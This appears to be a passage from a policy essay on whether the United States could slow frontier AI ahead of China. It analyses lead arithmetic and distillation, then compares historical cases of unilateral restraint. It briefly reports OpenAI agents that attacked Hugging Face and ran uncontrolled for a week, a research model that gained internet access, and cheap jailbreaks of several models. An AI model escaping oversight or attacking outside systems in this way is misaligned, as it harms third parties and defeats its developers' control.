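The forecast also requires China's progress to slow sharply. If the United States was eight months ahead in May 2026, a 12-month lead by January 2028 would mean that China advanced at 80 per cent of the American speed for 20 months, and a 24-month lead would mean only 20 per cent. The 12-month lead is plausible if chips are as scarce in China as Anthropic believes, but the 24-month lead would be a drastic change from the past three years, in which China has stayed a few months behind while advancing at a similar pace.

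Earlier forecasts of this kind have been too confident. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, written soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, argued that the American lead was large enough to allow strict safety rules. It also predicted that export controls would almost certainly keep China from getting the chips needed for the next generation of models. Chinese companies have since built several generations of models, partly with American chips.

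### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose that the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed for T months. A share d of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, so the follower slows too, to 1 − d + ds of its normal speed. Over the T months the leader advances by sT and the follower by (1 − d + ds)T. The difference comes out of the lead:

lead afterwards = L − (1 − d)(1 − s)T.

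Suppose a leader is eight months ahead and halves its speed for a year. If none of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, d is 0 and the lead shrinks by six months, to two. If half of it does, d is 0.5 and the lead shrinks by only three months, to five.

The table shows how many months the leader could spend at half speed before the follower drew level.

| Lead at the start | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
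| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 8 months | 16 | 32 | 64 |

It therefore seems that the leader could slow down modestly and stay ahead on any of the recent estimates. On Lifland's estimate, the wait that Amodei wants the law to require would shorten the lead by at most two months. After a long slowdown, the leader would probably still be ahead only if d is high. If d is 0, the follower will reach any given level of ability L months after a full-speed leader would have, whatever the leader does to its own laboratories. With an eight-month lead, slowing down would then delay the first dangerous system by at most eight months.

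The formula gives every month of progress the same value, but Mowshowitz thinks the months are becoming "denser" as AI speeds up. When the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months, a leader eight months ahead had models that could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower's could. Now that task length doubles every four months, the same lead means tasks four times as long. Losing two months of the lead therefore matters more than it used to, though two months of extra safety work may also achieve more if AI helps with the research.

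### How much China's progress depends on America's

Nobody has measured d. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and K3's test results fit the accusation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation can copy only the outputs that users can see, and American companies train their public models to refuse requests for hacking tools, so a copied model should be weak at hacking, as K3 is. American companies do not block advanced mathematics, so K3's weakness there needs another explanation, perhaps a shortage of computing power.

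There is evidence that other Chinese organisations use distillation too. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet describing distillation as a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had distilled OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems.

Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries. Moonshot attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency to its own changes, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. American laboratories have adopted several techniques pioneered by Chinese ones. Published research reaches both countries, so an American slowdown would deprive China only of the papers American laboratories would otherwise have published. On this evidence, d is probably well above 0 and well below 1,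 which is too wide a range to settle how long a slowdown could safely last.

Even a follower that copies heavily might not slow down as soon as the leader does. A company eight months behind has eight months of American releases to learn from, and it could keep up its normal pace until it had nearly caught up. The leader would then lose its lead as quickly as if d were 0, but the follower would find it hard to overtake it. Copying may therefore do more to prevent China from overtaking the United States than to preserve the American lead.

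China depends on American chips, but Moonshot would keep the chips it already has if an American laboratory slowed down. According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 on American chips. By the end of July, the company was reportedly seeking newer ones from Nvidia for its next model. Two of its larger competitors, Alibaba and ByteDance, reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in south-east Asian data centres, which export law does not cover.

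Tighter controls could lower China's normal speed. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages already lengthen the time Chinese laboratories need for each round of improvement. If controls cut China's speed by a quarter, a leader that started eight months ahead and spent a year at half speed would finish five months ahead, even if d were 0. Without the controls, the same result would require d = 0.5. This helps explain why Amodei wants to combine restraint at home with pressure abroad.

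### Pacing AI alone

*America First*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter mtslive, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development without a treaty. It starts from an apparent contradiction between two claims, occasionally made by the same people: that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. If copying is important enough, slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies too. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a similar point about companies, writing that each laboratory has "a unilateral slowdown button that slows down all the other labs".

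The essay also distinguishes slowing public releases from slowing internal progress. American companies could keep improving their models in private but release them less often, which would leave their rivals with less to copy. Suppose that d is 0.5, American companies release improvements at half the usual rate, and their internal work continues at full speed. China's progress then falls to 75 per cent of its usual speed, and an eight-month American lead grows to 11 months over a year.

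Slower releases would give the public more time to prepare for each new ability, such as finding flaws in banking software. But they would not slow the automation of AI research, which worries Amodei most, because companies do that work inside their own laboratories. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. They had reportedly been out of control for a week before OpenAI noticed. Slower releases, the kind of slowdown that best protects the American lead, would therefore do little about accidents inside American companies.

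The essay describes its argument as speculation. It proposes estimating d by measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from the public abilities of American ones. If that share were high, American restraint might work nearly as well as a global agreement and would be much quicker to arrange.

### What sort of public good AI safety is

Even if the leader stayed ahead, its restraint would be worthwhile only if it made the world safer. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), classified public goods by how people's efforts combine. He imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the whole island's safety depends on whoever builds the lowest section. By contrast, if several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, one hit saves the whole city. Barrett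 later classified global problems in a similar way.

The table shows what happens when three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 2, and the first then raises its effort to 14.

| What counts | Example | Result before | Result after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sum of efforts | Cutting carbon emissions | 18 | 22 |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | 2 | 2 |
| The best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | 10 | 14 |

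AI safety includes work of each kind. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control powerful models and publishes it, every other laboratory can use it, so research is close to a best-effort good. A leading nation can do much of this research alone. But laboratories still have to apply the method, and a model that escapes from the least careful one could harm everyone.

One developer can lower the total risk of such accidents even if the others do nothing, so preventing them is not a pure weakest-effort good either. Suppose that two developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If only one halves its risk to 5 per cent, the total falls to 14.5 per cent. When the individual risks are this small, the combined risk is close to their sum.

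The leader's caution reduces total risk by less when the rival is reckless. If the rival's risk were 30 per cent, halving the leader's 10 per cent would lower the total from 37 per cent to 33.5. The benefit can also disappear if the rival responds by speeding up. In the original example, if the rival's risk rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the total is 19.25 per cent, slightly above the 19 per cent it was before the leader took more care. The rival's risk would have to rise by nearly half, to about 14.7 per cent, to cancel the whole gain.

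### Would China become more reckless?

A Chinese company that saw a chance to take first place might well cut its testing. But scarce chips limit how much faster it could go, and some of its progress would slow if America's did. A leader that slows down also puts less pressure on its rivals to hurry.

Chinese developers appear to take fewer precautions at present. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, given a common jailbreak, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by AISI and CAISI, and anyone can now download the model and remove them.

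These tests concern misuse more than loss of control, and a laboratory's nationality does not reliably predict either. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found that tricking xAI's Grok 4.5 into helping with a cyberattack or a weapon cost only about $60, while Fable 5 and an OpenAI model resisted cheap tricks. The worst known incidents of AI agents attacking outside systems in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, but more advanced laboratories have more capable agents to lose control of and may also disclose more incidents.

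China's government may not want a race to the most powerful system. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that its policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services and are not trying to reach AGI. In July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restrictions on advanced models, possibly including limits on open-weight releases. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer expects China to grow more cautious for the same reason as the United States, since a freely available model that is good at hacking would threaten Chinese networks too. If he is right, the risk from China might fall without a treaty, though he acknowledges that his forecast may seem naive.

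### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were a small test of going first. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

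OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and it did not visibly lose its place. The top two models on Artificial Analysis's index came from Anthropic and OpenAI in July, and again on 17 November. A company can evidently stop for a couple of weeks to repair a specific fault and remain near the front.

But the two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the earlier one covered only part of OpenAI's training. Even a complete stop of that length would shorten a lead of four to eight months by less than a month. OpenAI also chose when to stop and could restart as soon as it was ready, whereas Congress might take months to lift a legal limit. The rankings also don't show how much better OpenAI's November model would have been without the pauses.

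The stakes are also different for a nation. A company that falls to third place can raise money, hire engineers and try again, while the same government protects it and its rivals. A country that falls behind in military technology has no such protection. OpenAI's experience supports pausing briefly after an accident, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the United States could develop AI at half speed for a year.

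### Keeping the lead in reserve

Some people who accept that a slowdown may be necessary still oppose using up any of the lead now. In May, Anthropic said a long lead would give democracies time to set rules and leverage that would make Beijing more willing to discuss safety. A country can use each month of its lead only once, and the best time may be just before AI becomes able to do most AI research, when the danger is greatest and researchers can study the systems that cause it. Bostrom prefers moving fast and then pausing briefly near the end for similar reasons.

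The value of saving a slowdown for later depends on whether the lead will still be there. Suppose a month of slowdown would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points today, or by 0.3 points in an emergency two years from now. Saving the month is better only if the chance of still having it, and of using it in time, is more than one in three. The lead could disappear if thieves steal a model or China solves its chip shortage, and officials might fail to recognise the emergency. Some safety work also has to start early, because a laboratory cannot invent containment methods and train inspectors in the last few weeks.

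Someone must also have the power to use the lead as a reserve. The United States as a whole leads by four to eight months, but its top companies are much closer to one another. If Anthropic alone stopped in an emergency, OpenAI or Google would soon take its place. Washington would therefore have to stop all of them together, and it has no AI safety law that would let it do so.

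## What happened when countries restrained themselves first

Nobody can know how China would respond if the United States slowed its AI companies. But countries have restrained themselves before their rivals did, and six of those cases show what the first country gave up, what it lost, who followed and who cheated.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain dominated the slave trade when Parliament banned it in 1807. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies, which relied on slave labour, produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape describe Britain's subsequent campaign against the trade as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867,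 and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. The same share of American output today would be about $550 billion a year.

The navy, the diplomats and the special courts account for only 0.05 per cent. The largest items are the loss of the slave trade itself, at 0.55 per cent, and reduced exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54. Most of the estimate is therefore income Britain would have earned by continuing the trade, which nobody can observe. The items add up to 1.95 per cent, but the total seems to leave out 0.17 for lost exports to West Africa, perhaps because the slave trade figure already includes them.

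Abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain quickly. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, and France, Spain and Portugal had agreed in principle to end the trade by 1817, but none of them would accept effective enforcement. Slavers changed flags and still shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, compared with about 771,000 in the 1790s. Meanwhile, Britain suffered the disadvantage that opponents of early AI rules fear. Over 35 years, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

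Britain used force to stop slave trading that its example had not stopped. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban that year. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. But Britain could coerce only weaker countries. American anger made it back down after it claimed a right in 1841 to check ships flying the American flag, and again after it began stopping slavers in Cuban waters in 1858. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against mythologising the campaign and concludes that liberal governments should use force sparingly.

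Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade for sixty years mainly because of domestic politics. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestants outside the Church of England, who made up about 21 per cent of voters after 1832 and could decide close elections. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery, and they saw it as part of a wider corruption at home. Politicians who did not share their zeal gave them what they wanted in order to stay in power, an arrangement that Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". A study of parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), also found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols.

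Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for foreigners alone could have sustained such a sacrifice. By their reasoning, a costly American limit on AI would last longer if its supporters could swing elections and feared for their own country, as Bernie Sanders does.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

The United States gave up much less in 1978, when it banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, but manufacturers could switch to other propellants, some of them cheaper, or to pumps.

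Sweden, Canada and Norway had adopted similar bans by 1981. The European Community, which had a large CFC industry, only cut its use in spray cans by 30 per cent and capped its production capacity. World production fell for a while, then rose again in the 1980s as companies used more CFCs in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. The American ban had delayed the growth in production, but it had not led the other large producers to stop.

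Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the first members agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members from 1990, or sell CFCs to them from 1993. These limits put more pressure on non-members as membership grew. A refrigerator maker could afford to lose its sales to member countries if they were a tenth of its output, but not if they were nine tenths. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

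Substitutes made all this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop replacements for the remaining uses in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers had already lost their spray-can business, so they also had reason to want limits on foreign competitors.

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it long-term benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. The United States would therefore have gained even by paying for this public good alone, so the case provides little evidence that a country will accept a net loss for the world's benefit.

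Some people cheated on the CFC ban. Smugglers sold the chemicals in the 1990s, and from about 2013 factories in eastern China released large amounts of one of them. This was hard to hide because the gas drifted abroad, and scientists traced the emissions using air samples from South Korea and Japan. By 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply.

### Bribes to foreign officials

In the 1970s more than 450 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, at home and abroad, totalling over $300 million. Congress responded in December 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials to get business. Companies in other rich countries could still pay such bribes, and some could deduct them from their taxes.

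Economists disagree about how much business companies lost because of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981) surveyed large companies. Most reported little or no effect on their overseas sales, but more than 30 per cent of those doing business abroad said they had lost some. Among the 28 aircraft and construction companies that answered a separate questionnaire, 54 per cent reported harm. These figures reflect the companies' own impressions, and the companies had an interest in complaining.

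Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, compared America's market share in countries where the law was thought to hurt exports with its share elsewhere, and found no difference. Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found by contrast that four measures of American business in countries where bribery was common all fell sharply after 1977. He also found no significant fall in the importance of bribery to foreign business, so companies from other countries presumably kept paying bribes. Earlier work by Beck, Maher and Tschoegl, summarised in *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* (2024), found losses where the United States had no regional advantage. These results are compatible if the damage was concentrated in certain places and in industries that depend on a few large government contracts.

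By 1997 the Commerce Department had counted 36 contracts, worth $11 billion, that American companies had lost since mid-1994 amid allegations of foreign bribery. Their value was roughly half a per cent of American goods exports over that period, although the department thought the true losses were much larger.

No other country passed a similar law for about twenty years. American companies lobbied against the law for a decade, but according to Gutterman, in *Easier Done Than Said*, getting it repealed would have meant defending bribery in public. They had more success asking Washington to hold their competitors to similar rules. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement through the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies. American officials pressed for one for years and were particularly harsh about Germany. The Los Angeles Times article *29 Countries Commit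 to Pact Against Bribery* quotes the head of IBM's Berlin office, who thought most German businessmen were willing to give up bribes, but not "before any of the other countries". In November 1997 negotiators from 33 countries approved a convention that required them all to make foreign bribery a crime.

Many of those countries then enforced their new laws weakly, so the United States began prosecuting foreign companies itself. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, count only 53 successful prosecutions under the American law from 1977 to 2004, almost none against foreign companies. There were more than 300 over the next fifteen years, over a third of them against foreign companies. Companies from OECD countries then invested less in highly corrupt countries, and foreign companies cut their investment at least as much as American ones did. The law no longer put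 American companies at a disadvantage against rivals from other rich countries, mainly because many of those rivals sold shares or did business in the United States, which gave it jurisdiction over them.

President Trump paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law in February 2025, citing American competitiveness, as Weiss (2025) reports in *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) records a new guilty plea in a case that began more than a decade earlier. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, concludes that the pause, together with staff cuts and changes to sanctions, weakened American leadership. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe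 will uphold the rules without American help. Fear of foreign competition persisted after 47 years of the law and 27 years of the convention, but by then the rules no longer depended entirely on the United States, which had started them.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stock. The United States hardly needed these weapons, because germs act slowly, the wind can blow them back on the troops who release them, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a major attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that biological weapons might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States stood to gain if nobody had them.

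Britain had already proposed a treaty, and the Soviet Union dropped its objections in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. It bans countries from developing or stockpiling these weapons but does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. It set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, smallpox and plague for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

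Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme before emigrating to the United States, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting their former weapons sites in December 1991. American restraint had not reassured him because he had no way to check it. Although the United States had given up its biological weapons, its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, so the secret Soviet arsenal did not overturn the military balance. A secret lead in advanced AI might overturn it.

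### Two pauses in nuclear testing

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that one country could start to reverse an arms race by itself. In a 1961 talk reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), he observed that each hostile move in the Cold War provoked a matching one, and he hoped that friendly moves would do the same. He called his method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly as follows:

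1. One country publicly announces a small concession and the date on which it will begin.
2. It carries out the concession on time, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
3. It invites the rival to reply with a concession of its own choosing.
4. If the rival replies, the first country takes a larger step. If not, it may try a few more small ones.
5. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to defend itself and responds firmly if the rival tries to take advantage.

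The steps start small because each is partly a test of the rival's intentions. Suppose a country loses 2 if the rival ignores a step and gains 3 if the rival reciprocates. The step is worth taking if the chance of reciprocation is above 40 per cent. A step ten times as large would need the same odds, but the country would risk losing 20 before it had learned anything about its rival.

The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* says that President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More gestures followed, which Washington and Moscow discussed informally but neither negotiated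 in detail nor verified, according to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

The United States gave up little by pausing, since it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could keep testing underground. About two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. Atmospheric explosions were also easy to detect from abroad. The pause was not the only cause of the treaty, because the three governments had been negotiating for years, and Kennedy announced the pause and new talks in Moscow in the same speech. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

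The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the episode in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He found that by the autumn the White House thought hopes had risen too high, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching. The thaw slowed even though the Soviet Union had reciprocated Kennedy's concessions.

Mikhail Gorbachev took a larger step on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Soviet Union extended the pause several times and let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main test site. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after nearly 19 months.

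President Ronald Reagan's government had reasons to refuse that did not apply in 1963. It wanted to test new warheads and work on missile defence, which a ban on all tests would have prevented. It also suspected that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before stopping. An earlier pause made that suspicion more credible. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union suddenly resumed in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history that October. American forces were not ready to test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

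Gorbachev's pause may still have done some good. By allowing the sensors, the Soviet Union showed that it would accept foreign monitoring on its territory, and it accepted more monitoring in the missile treaty of December 1987. Gorbachev announced another pause in October 1991, and this time Congress halted American tests a year later. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had much less use for new warheads.

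### Missiles that destroy satellites

The most recent case began on 18 April 2022, when the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968 had left more than 6,300 pieces of debris, which endanger other satellites and space crews. In June 2022, the International Space Station had to dodge fragments from a Russian test seven months earlier, according to Secure World Foundation, a space policy research group.

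The United States gave up almost nothing with its pledge on anti-satellite (ASAT) testing. The pledge confirmed what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The United States also relies on satellites more than any other country, so it gains the most from less debris. The pledge's wording would still allow some development of the weapons, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022).

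By the end of 2022, nine countries had joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* puts the number at 34 after the whole European Union signed up in 2023. Most were American allies that had never destroyed a satellite. Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that had, still had not joined by 2026. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against and India abstaining.

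Countries can disrupt satellites without destroying them, for example by jamming their signals. New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026) reports that armed forces still rely mainly on these methods in conflict, while research on space weapons of all kinds is spreading. Destroying one satellite also achieves less now that many networks have hundreds or thousands of them. The countries that refused to make the pledge may therefore have held back for reasons that had little to do with it.

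### What made others follow

The table compares the cases, with the two nuclear pauses listed separately.

| Restraint | Cost to the first country | Who followed, and when | Who cheated or stayed out | What made others follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain bans slave trading, 1807 | About 1.8% of national income a year | Several states on paper by 1817, Brazil in 1850, Cuba in 1867 | Slavers who changed flags | Naval force |
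| US bans CFC spray cans, 1978 | Very small | Three countries by 1981, a treaty in 1987 | Smugglers and some Chinese factories | Substitutes, trade limits and aid |
| US bans foreign bribery, 1977 | Disputed, and probably concentrated in a few industries | 33 countries in 1997 | Countries that did not enforce the convention | American pressure, then prosecutions |
| US renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Very small | A treaty in 1972 | Soviet Union | Little military value |
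| US pauses atmospheric tests, 1963 | Small | Soviet Union and Britain, within eight weeks | France and China | A shared wish for a treaty, and tests underground |
| Soviet Union pauses all tests, 1985 | Delay to its weapons programme | Nobody at the time | United States | – |
| US renounces destructive satellite tests, 2022 | Almost none | 34 countries by 2023 | Russia, China and India | Low cost, and fear of debris |

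Governments acted more quickly when they had little to give up, but this did not guarantee that a rival would follow. Russia and China could dismiss the satellite pledge because the United States was giving up something it did not want anyway. Rivals that strongly wanted to continue usually stopped only when a more powerful country penalized them for continuing, as Britain did with Brazil and the United States did with foreign companies that paid bribes. Being able to see whether a country was complying mattered most after an agreement. The Soviet Union kept its promise on atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect, but broke its promise on biological weapons, which they could not.

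There are too few cases to separate these influences reliably, but four conditions recur. The next table shows which of them a limit on the pace of frontier AI would meet.

| Case | Cheap substitute | Visible compliance | Power to enforce | Little use to the first country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slave trade | No | Partly | Yes, against weak states | No |
| CFC spray cans | Yes | Yes | Yes, through trade | Yes |
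| Foreign bribery | No | No | Yes, from about 2005 | No |
| Biological weapons | Yes, nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes, underground tests | Yes | No | Partly |
| All nuclear tests, 1985 | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Destructive satellite tests | Yes, jamming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pace of frontier AI | No | Partly | Partly | No |

A laboratory that slows its research cannot get a more capable model as soon by other means. A limit on AI would be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons but harder than the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because satellites can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. The United States could deny advanced chips to countries that raced ahead and stop their companies from selling to American customers. But China makes some of its own chips and has a huge home market, so it is more like the nineteenth-century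 United States, which Britain could not coerce, than like Brazil. As for the last condition, frontier AI is the technology in which the American government most wants to lead.

Narrower limits would work better. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. Like moving nuclear tests underground, this allows the work to continue in a safer form. The United States could require the same of all its developers at modest cost and invite China to follow. This would also fit Osgood's advice to start small, except that China could not easily verify that American companies were complying.

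Rivals were also usually slow to follow. Most estimates put the American lead in AI at eight months at most, and 1963 is the only case here in which a rival followed that quickly. The OECD convention took nearly twenty years, and Brazil held out for more than forty. A country can endure a trading disadvantage for decades, as Britain did, but a lead of a few months would be gone long before then if China's progress did not depend on America's.

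### Failures that few people remember

People looking for countries that restrained themselves first tend to find the cases that led to treaties. President Jimmy Carter's two attempts in 1977 were much less successful. He stopped American companies from extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, hoping to discourage other countries from producing a material that can be used in bombs, but France, Britain and Japan continued with their own plans. He also limited American arms sales, but no other large exporter joined him, and talks with the Soviet Union collapsed in 1978. Reagan reversed both policies in 1981.

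Chemical weapons are another example. The United States stopped producing them in 1969, the year Nixon renounced biological weapons, while the Soviet Union kept adding to its stock. The United States resumed production in 1987. A treaty banning chemical weapons followed in 1993, after the Cold War ended. If the table included these failures, going first would look much less promising.

Britain's ban on the slave trade, the costliest of the successes, is still an imperfect guide to AI. When Parliament passed the ban, West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income, and British sea power did not depend on it. The navy had defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar two years earlier. No country that moved first in the six cases expected its whole economic and military position to depend on what it was giving up, but many American officials now expect that of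 AI.

The nearest parallel is the atomic bomb, and in that case the leading country did not restrain itself first. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, but it would give up its bombs only once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted any inspections, and the talks failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949. Stalin's programme was well under way by 1946, so American restraint might not have stopped it.
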